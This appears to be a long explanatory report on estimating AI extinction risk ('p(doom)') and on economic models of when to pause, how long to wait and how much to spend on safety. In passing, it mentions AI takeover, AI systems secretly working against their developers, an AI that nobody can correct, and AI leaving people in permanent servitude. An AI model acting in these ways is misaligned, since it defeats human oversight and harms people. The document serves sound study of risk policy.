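An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, defended the use of probabilities by arguing that the alternative is vaguer. People who call a risk "negligible" are also making an estimate, but nobody else can tell what it is. Numbers also make forecasters more accountable, because others can see who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress.

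The defence used Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. In the weeks before the invasion, some commentators wrote that it would not happen. The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Readers could follow the growing danger more easily from these numbers than from the conflicting articles. But forecasters could draw on many past wars, and the answer came within months. The example therefore supports putting numbers on possible warning signs of an AI catastrophe more than on the catastrophe itself.

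Numerical probabilities can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. In September 2026, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would take this for an expert estimate based on evidence. Researchers can make this misunderstanding less likely by explaining that the number is a personal judgement and giving their reasons. If they say only that the risk is "serious", listeners will not know whether they mean 0.1% or 50%.

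### Ignorance as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that the future of AI is too uncertain to predict and that humanity should go ahead anyway. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He also thinks people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated society that works.

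Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is not a reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone. That would not make the risk 1%, because the possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding to the list.

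Alexander also shows that choosing different past cases can produce almost any answer. Humanity has survived all hundred or so major inventions since farming began, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species, such as *Homo erectus*, arose from an earlier one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor see this problem as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy. Alexander thinks people should still make a best guess, and his own was 33%.

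He adds that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. As with the list of alien motives, the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so ignorance by itself is a poor argument for either a high or a low figure. A choice between extinction and survival gives 50% for extinction, while a choice between extinction, great prosperity and little change gives 33%. Giving a 50% chance to each of the four escapes that Cappelen and colleagues described gives 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, argues that treating the possibilities evenly should lead to a higher probability of doom than they first suggested.

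Cowen has a better argument that does not depend on ignorance. Marginal Revolution readers had grown up in a long period of American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he thought this period was ending whatever anyone did about AI. If the status quo will not last, AI should not be compared with it. Cowen also thought AI could bring great benefits and help with other existential risks, and that waiting might let China take the lead. These considerations are relevant, but they are forecasts, and someone who believes that nobody can foresee the effects of AI should not be very confident in them.

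### Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom)

Some people who expect a catastrophe dislike p(doom) as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave five reasons in a social media thread, which a LessWrong member reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*:

- The risk depends on what people do, so a useful estimate has to specify a course of action.
- Two people can give the same number and have completely different ideas about how events will unfold.
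- The numbers are very rough, and people may distort their own intuitions by forcing them into numerical form. Yudkowsky avoids doing this himself.
- Most people have had no training in giving probabilities that match how often things happen.
- People use the number as a badge of identity, like a star sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the first problem with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but somebody would still need to deflect the asteroids for it to stay that low. A low p(doom) can likewise depend on the expectation that governments will act, and the estimate will no longer apply if officials treat it as a reason not to.

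In the comments on the LessWrong post, several people defended assigning probabilities to clearly defined events. One argued that AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of the future's value have very different probabilities and need separate estimates, like those Christiano gave in 2023. People who work on preventing a takeover also need estimates for particular situations, such as when AI systems secretly work against their developers or when a responsible company has a three-year lead. The post's author suggested separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk, which also depends on how sensibly humanity behaves.

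Asking people for separate numbers addresses the first of Yudkowsky's reasons and part of the second. But it does not make them better at estimating probabilities, and with more numbers to estimate, untrained people have more chances to make mistakes.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Answering requires them to talk about actions, but it still involves probabilities. No policy can guarantee survival, so people first have to decide whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or something lower. They also need to know who would carry out the policy. One commenter compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

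### Planning for several futures

Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend the same approach to AGI. Planners would choose futures that are plausible, important and hard to prepare for, and then look for policies that do reasonably well in all of them. The review is about when AGI will arrive, but the approach also works for disagreements about how dangerous it will be.

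Some preparations are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts in government, learning to test AI models, tracking progress and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on a particular forecast. Introducing strict safety rules soon makes more sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes more sense if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their examples of such evidence include AI completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

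They do not want these milestones to trigger automatic responses. AI has passed many earlier milestones without much change in policy, and it is hard to know in advance what passing one will mean. The right moment to act also differs by subject. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company that built it can use it. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the statistics, but by then governments need to have built the systems for delivering it.

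Preparing for the worst also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument that a catastrophe would be worse than some wasted money can justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of their recommended preparations will come too late.

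### When the number decides

An example with invented figures shows when a government needs to know the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, so each percentage point of risk has an expected cost of 1 unit. The government could ask companies for voluntary safety reports, which would cost 0.05 units and remove 5% of whatever risk there is. It could test models independently before release, which would cost 0.1 units and remove 20% of the risk. Or it could pause AI development, which would cost 5 units because it delays the benefits of AI, and would remove 60% of the risk. The table adds the cost of each policy to the expected cost of the remaining risk.

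| Policy | Total cost if the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 1.00 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| Voluntary reports | 1.00 | 9.55 | 47.55 |
| Independent tests | 0.90 | 8.10 | 40.10 |
| Pause | 5.40 | 9.00 | 25.00 |

If a pause is politically impossible, independent tests are the best policy at all three levels of risk (1%, 10% and 50%), so the government does not need to know which is correct. If a pause is possible, tests are still best at 1% and 10%, but the pause is much better at 50%. The two policies are equally good at a risk of about 12%, and above that the pause is better.

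Even the tests cost more than they save if the risk is below 0.5%, so a government that accepted the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would not introduce them just to reduce that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's condition is that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. The tests would meet it only if they had other benefits worth more than 0.1 units, such as finding ordinary security flaws.

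The cutoff also depends on how well a pause works. If a pause removed only 30% of the risk, the cutoff would rise from about 12% to 49%. If a pause would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, no probability of catastrophe could justify it. So part of their disagreement with supporters of a pause is about what a pause would achieve, and a more accurate p(doom) would not settle that part.

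Englander recommends first working out the cutoffs, the probabilities at which the decision would change, then finding the range of plausible estimates, and doing more research only if a cutoff lies within that range. In the example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10% would choose tests in either case, so finding out which is correct would be worth nothing. Someone who thinks 5% and 20% are equally likely would want tests at 5% and a pause at 20%. Without knowing which is correct, this person's best choice is a pause, with an expected loss of 10. Finding out before choosing would reduce the expected loss to 8.55, which is worth as much as removing almost 1.5 percentage points of risk.

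Rough estimates are often enough to apply a cutoff. In a debate about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. If the cutoff is 12%, either of them could be wrong by a factor of five without changing which policy he should support.

A government whose advisers disagree that much might look for the policy whose largest possible mistake is smallest. If the true risk is 50%, tests are 15.1 units worse than a pause. A pause is at most 4.5 units worse than tests, when the risk is 1%. By this standard a pause is the safer choice, although tests are better at two of the three levels of risk. But if the government leaves out the 50% case as implausible, tests are best in both remaining cases. The government still has to judge how probable the cases are in order to decide which ones to plan for.

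## Economic models of growth, spending and extinction risk

The comparison between safety tests and a pause used invented gains and losses. Economists have tried to do better by starting from how people value income and survival, with figures that American agencies use to write safety rules. The best-known model is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford.

### When to stop using a risky technology

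Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in each year of use. Society uses it for *T* years and then switches it off. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and consumption stays constant afterwards. If consumption per person starts at *c*₀, it ends at *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). The aim is to choose the *T* that makes expected utility as large as possible:

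e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

An extra year of use brings a probability *δ* of losing *u*(*c*), the utility that people get from a year of life. It also raises consumption by a fraction *g*, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to utility, where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the expected loss equals the gain, so that *δ* × *u*(*c*) = *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

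*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the average American today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption per person is about $40,000. Population size and the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years, cancel out because they affect the loss and the gain equally.

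Suppose *g* is 10% and *δ* is 1%, so that *g*/*δ* is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, which is less than 10, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and society should stop using the AI when that value reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the utility of an extra dollar falls to half its previous level if the curvature is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3.

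A curvature of 1 gives logarithmic utility. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Consumption takes 40 years to reach that level at 10% growth, and the risk of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

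| Curvature | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If *δ* is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. With logarithmic utility, doubling the annual risk therefore changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none. Jones describes both values of *δ* as "completely made up", and 10% growth is five times the long-run American rate. The model shows which quantities matter, but it can't be used to determine how long to use AI.

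The rule's result also depends on income. A year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to someone with a low income, so a poor person has more to gain from the gamble than a rich person with the same attitude to risk.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In a second model by Jones, society makes a single choice between adopting AI, which carries one immediate risk of extinction, and continuing without it, which gives growth of 2% a year. The model also allows for a "singularity" in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

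With a curvature of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. If the alternative were to stay at today's consumption forever, the cutoff risk would be 14%, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 has an expected utility of 6, the same as today. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit, and on Jones's assumptions this halves the cutoff to 7.1%. With a curvature of 3, utility can never exceed 6.5 and the cutoff is 2.6%.

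Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption has infinite utility, which justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses curvatures above 1.

The upper limit on utility may be misleading over long periods. Houlden's forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends Jones's work, mentions the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the greatest utility that money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, for example, could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. If AI raised the limit from 7 to 12, infinite wealth would double today's utility, and the cutoff against a world with no growth would be 50% instead of 14%. Curvature estimates come from people's choices over ordinary ranges of income, so they provide little evidence of where such a limit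 lies.

### When AI also lowers death rates

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore considers a case in which it also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | Cutoff with 10% growth | With infinite consumption | With 10% growth and half the death rate | With infinite consumption and half the death rate |
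|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Lower mortality has a large effect because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. In the model, the weight on future utility falls each year by the death rate plus 1%. A constant utility of 1 a year is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 at the present death rate of 1%, and 1/0.015, or about 67, if that rate is halved to 0.5%. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, halving the death rate would offset a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody got any richer.

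This result depends on a very large medical gain. A fall in the death rate from 1% to 0.9% would add 11 years to life expectancy in the model, and by the same calculation would justify a risk of only 5%. The expert panel expected rapid AI progress to add ten years of life, which is much closer to this smaller gain than to a doubling.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones tries a discount rate so low that moving from the present death rate to the lower one multiplies the total weight on the future by 11. The cutoff then exceeds 90%, even at a curvature of 3. This is partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical benefit,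 the low discount rate instead lowers the cutoff at a curvature of 3 to 0.9%.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Treating it as worse would lower the cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, who would also die in an extinction. Calculations of expected years of life that favour going ahead usually rely on the same assumption.

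### Why another model gives a far lower cutoff

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. In their model, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, and everyone dies at once if they do not. In the April 2026 version of the paper, a planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would accept a 45% risk of extinction with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5, and about one in 87,000 with a curvature of 2.

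Jones's cutoff at a curvature of 2 is 4.9%, although he assumes much slower growth. Most of the difference between his cutoff and Growiec and Prettner's comes from how the two models value being alive. Jones scales utility so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year.

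With a curvature of 1.5, this assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Putting Jones's value of 6 into the same calculation raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. In both models, the cutoff falls steeply as curvature rises, but Growiec and Prettner's claim that AI must be almost completely safe depends on an implausible value of life.

The model also includes later disasters, for example because an AI has good goals at first but nobody can correct it when circumstances change. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss in 50 years counts for 22% as much as the same loss today, so the cutoff at a curvature of 1.5 rises to about 1.2% for a disaster at that date. With the same discounting, the planner would accept certain extinction if it were at least 196 years away, a choice that anyone who gives later generations equal weight would reject.

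*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining whether it would have reasons to help them. A lower probability of harm would make the risk more likely to fall below a given cutoff, but would not change the cutoff.

### Growth and danger without AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops as soon as society switches the AI off. Houlden assumes instead that the economy grows at 2% a year without it. In a case with nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk of extinction, this assumption cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, because each year of AI adds only eight percentage points of growth and extinction would destroy a future that would have grown richer without AI.

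Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with growth of 30% once the AI is in use. The pause helps only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the reduction in risk is the larger one. The greatest gain is about 3% of the discounted value of the future. With a curvature of 2, society would use the AI for only about five years, at a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the annual risk by a tenth removes only about half a percentage point of total risk, which is too little to make up for the delay.

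Longer pauses are better if risk keeps falling during the pause. If it falls by about 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which pausing is the best choice. The results still assume that a pause makes AI safer at a known rate, but that rate depends on what researchers do with the time.

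A world without advanced AI would still have dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, further development can reduce the total risk by producing protective inventions sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The paper finds that total risk is usually lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may be high. Below that rate, faster development makes people richer and safer. This weakens the case for stopping technology in general, but does not show that any particular AI system would lower the total risk.

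### Waiting when harm is irreversible

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a cautious conclusion without relying on curvature in the utility function. Their planner is indifferent to risk, adds up expected output and damage, and decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology that might turn out to be very harmful. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

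In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will eventually cause a disaster, after an average wait of 20 years. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, so the planner's estimate of this chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years and 3% after 40. If a disaster happens, half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the annual damage is between one and five times what they produce. The planner should start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

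If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies a longer wait because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. It also makes the distant benefits so large that a few years' delay loses only a small share of them. This holds only when the damage would be greater than what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

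Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this, as could a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, limited trials become more valuable and people learn less by waiting. This matters a great deal for superintelligence, because years without a catastrophe before anyone has built it are weak evidence that it will be safe. The disasters in their model also leave survivors who can change course, so the 40 and 60 years are not estimates of how long to delay a technology that might kill everyone.

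### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much it would be worth spending to make it safer. He first compares AI to Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the pandemic was short and nobody has established that 4% was the right amount.

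A more direct argument uses the $10 million that American agencies typically put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove only a little of it. Jones therefore derives a formula with three factors, in which *s* is the share of GDP to spend on safety:

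*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

The effectiveness of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values remaining life at 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

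In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% of GDP by assuming ten times the effectiveness and one-tenth the risk. Using the lower guess for both gives 0.18%, and using the higher guess for both gives about 15%.

In the full model, each further dollar spent on safety reduces risk by less than the one before. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and even unlimited spending could remove only half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

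| Assumption changed | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Except in the last row, these figures count only the interests of people alive today, so large spending on safety can be justified without concern for distant generations.

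Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% covered the whole period to 2100, so many of them may have put the risk for one decade below 0.24%.

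The value of a life and the size of the economy are established figures. The risk, the share of it that money can remove, the effectiveness of spending and the ten-year deadline are all guesses, as are the ranges used in the simulations. The average of 8.1% therefore reflects Jones's assumptions and is not a measurement. Nobody knows whether safety researchers could make good use of even 1% of GDP. But current spending is far below that level, and DT Next reported that it was 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. The case for spending more than now is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular amount, although someone who thinks the risk is negligible could reasonably reject both.

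Growiec and Prettner calculate even larger sums. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the remaining eighth would grow to today's level of consumption in seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. The 87.5% is the most the planner would pay for guaranteed safety, whereas Jones estimates how much to spend when spending has a limited effect on the risk.

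### Safety research and competition in newer models

The effectiveness of safety research is also the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). Gan considers a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying AI by more than a year, because a rival might catch up. The example uses the AI Futures Project's assumptions, under which development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of human control.

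To meet the monthly risk limit, safety research must make the most advanced model about 57 times less dangerous, or halve the danger nearly six times. On Gan's main assumption, each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk limit and this deadline.

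A policy of doing safety research first and then repeating the original development path can meet both, if research is productive enough. Computing power doubles every six months in the example, so a company that starts a year late can do the same research on AI's abilities with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The rest can go to customers or further safety work. In a version that puts all the spare computing power into safety, the risk of catastrophe is 8% at the lowest productivity for which the policy works. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Gan does not convert the lost services and the lower risk into a common unit, so readers have to judge whether the lower risk is worth the lost services.

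Jones and Gan both model a single decision-maker. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising companies. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. If the leading AI gets too far ahead of safety research, there is a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, each has a selfish reason to slow down, provided the other does too. At levels in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder to sustain if companies can hide their most advanced systems, because one could build up a lead before its rival noticed.

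The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they may race at a level of risk that a planner who counted everyone's lives would reject. Competition can even push companies into a gamble that is bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

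## Expected years of life and the case for accepting high risk

Jones found that longer lives can justify a much larger risk than extra wealth can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and measures both the risks and the benefits in years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The working paper shocked some of his admirers because he was best known for arguing that humanity should reduce existential risk for the sake of future generations.

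### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about developing AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He thinks some critics are wrong to compare AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play stays safe. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the danger, the years to be gained and the chance that a better surgeon will soon be available.

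About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. His answer is true of each person now alive, at least without some other medical breakthrough, but not of humanity, which has outlived every earlier generation. Much of the dispute about Bostrom's paper comes from this difference.

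### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure *x*, launching raises life expectancy if:

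(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The cutoff risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success raised people's remaining years from 40 to only 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after success were also twice as good as life now, the cutoff would rise to 67%.

The 97% cutoff depends heavily on a cure for ageing. With only the ten extra years that the expert panel expected from rapid AI progress, the cutoff would be 20%. The panel's answer does not refute the 1,400-year figure, because the panel was not forecasting the effects of a superintelligence that works as intended. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative, since AI might also prevent accidents and infections. In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

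The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people got it, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the cutoff would fall to 77%. Some readers objected that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for example in permanent servitude, which would lower the cutoff further. Bostrom points out that the acceptable chance of misalignment could instead be higher than 97%, because his *x* is the chance that everyone dies, and a misaligned AI might leave many people alive.

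### How long to wait

People can also wait for safety research to make a launch less dangerous. Bostrom models the wait with a constant death rate of 2.5% a year before launch, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years.

Suppose that launching now has a 20% risk of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving each person 1,400 more years of life. During a year's wait, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes and lose that chance. Averaged over everyone, the loss is 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years. People also gain about one year of ordinary life before the launch, which reduces the loss to about 27. Each percentage point off the risk adds 1% of 1,400, or 14 years. Waiting a year therefore increases expected years of life if it lowers the risk by more than 27/14, or about two percentage points.

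The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *P* be the current risk, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Waiting pays as long as:

*r* × *P* > *m*₀ × (1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Solving for *P* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies this formula and gives Bostrom's waiting times for three levels of risk today.

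| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% now | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress makes long waits unnecessary, and very slow progress makes them pointless unless the risk is extreme. The longest waits are for high risks that fall slowly. One reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model found that the best wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year is 31.4 years, not the 14.3 reported in the paper.

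The exact length of life after success matters much less here than in the first calculation. If people could live forever, the launch level for a risk that falls by 10% a year would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. But if success added just ten years, people should wait until the risk was below 4%.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last: a discount rate of 3% a year, a quality of life that doubles after success, and diminishing marginal utility from extra years of life. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year.

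| Assumptions | Risk is 20% now | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a much larger effect on the original choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the cutoff for acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also has a large effect when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

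Improving life after success makes an earlier launch more attractive, but only up to a point, because even if that life were infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of reaching it. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, they should never launch at a risk above 34%. A large improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, which then favors an earlier launch because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

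To account for diminishing utility, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics, which make the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and twice as many years, but would accept it for about 2.6 times as many. The estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of how people value their thousandth year. With all three complications included, people who face a 50% risk today would still launch once the risk had fallen to about 21%.

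### The old, the sick and the poor

People with fewer years left have more reason to launch early. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under the formula someone with ten years left should launch once the risk has fallen to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it reaches 13%. People whose lives are bad now also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, though he does not calculate how much earlier.

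This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the stronger claim because they have not yet had their seventy years, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that people may value extra years less because old age brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI could cure. He adds that many old people want to live longer even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

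### Advancing quickly, then pausing

Safety research may become much more productive once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk. Safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until AGI is ready, which brings it to 39%. If the launch is then paused, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause lasts about 1.3 years, by which time the risk is 20%, because another year would lower it by only one more percentage point.

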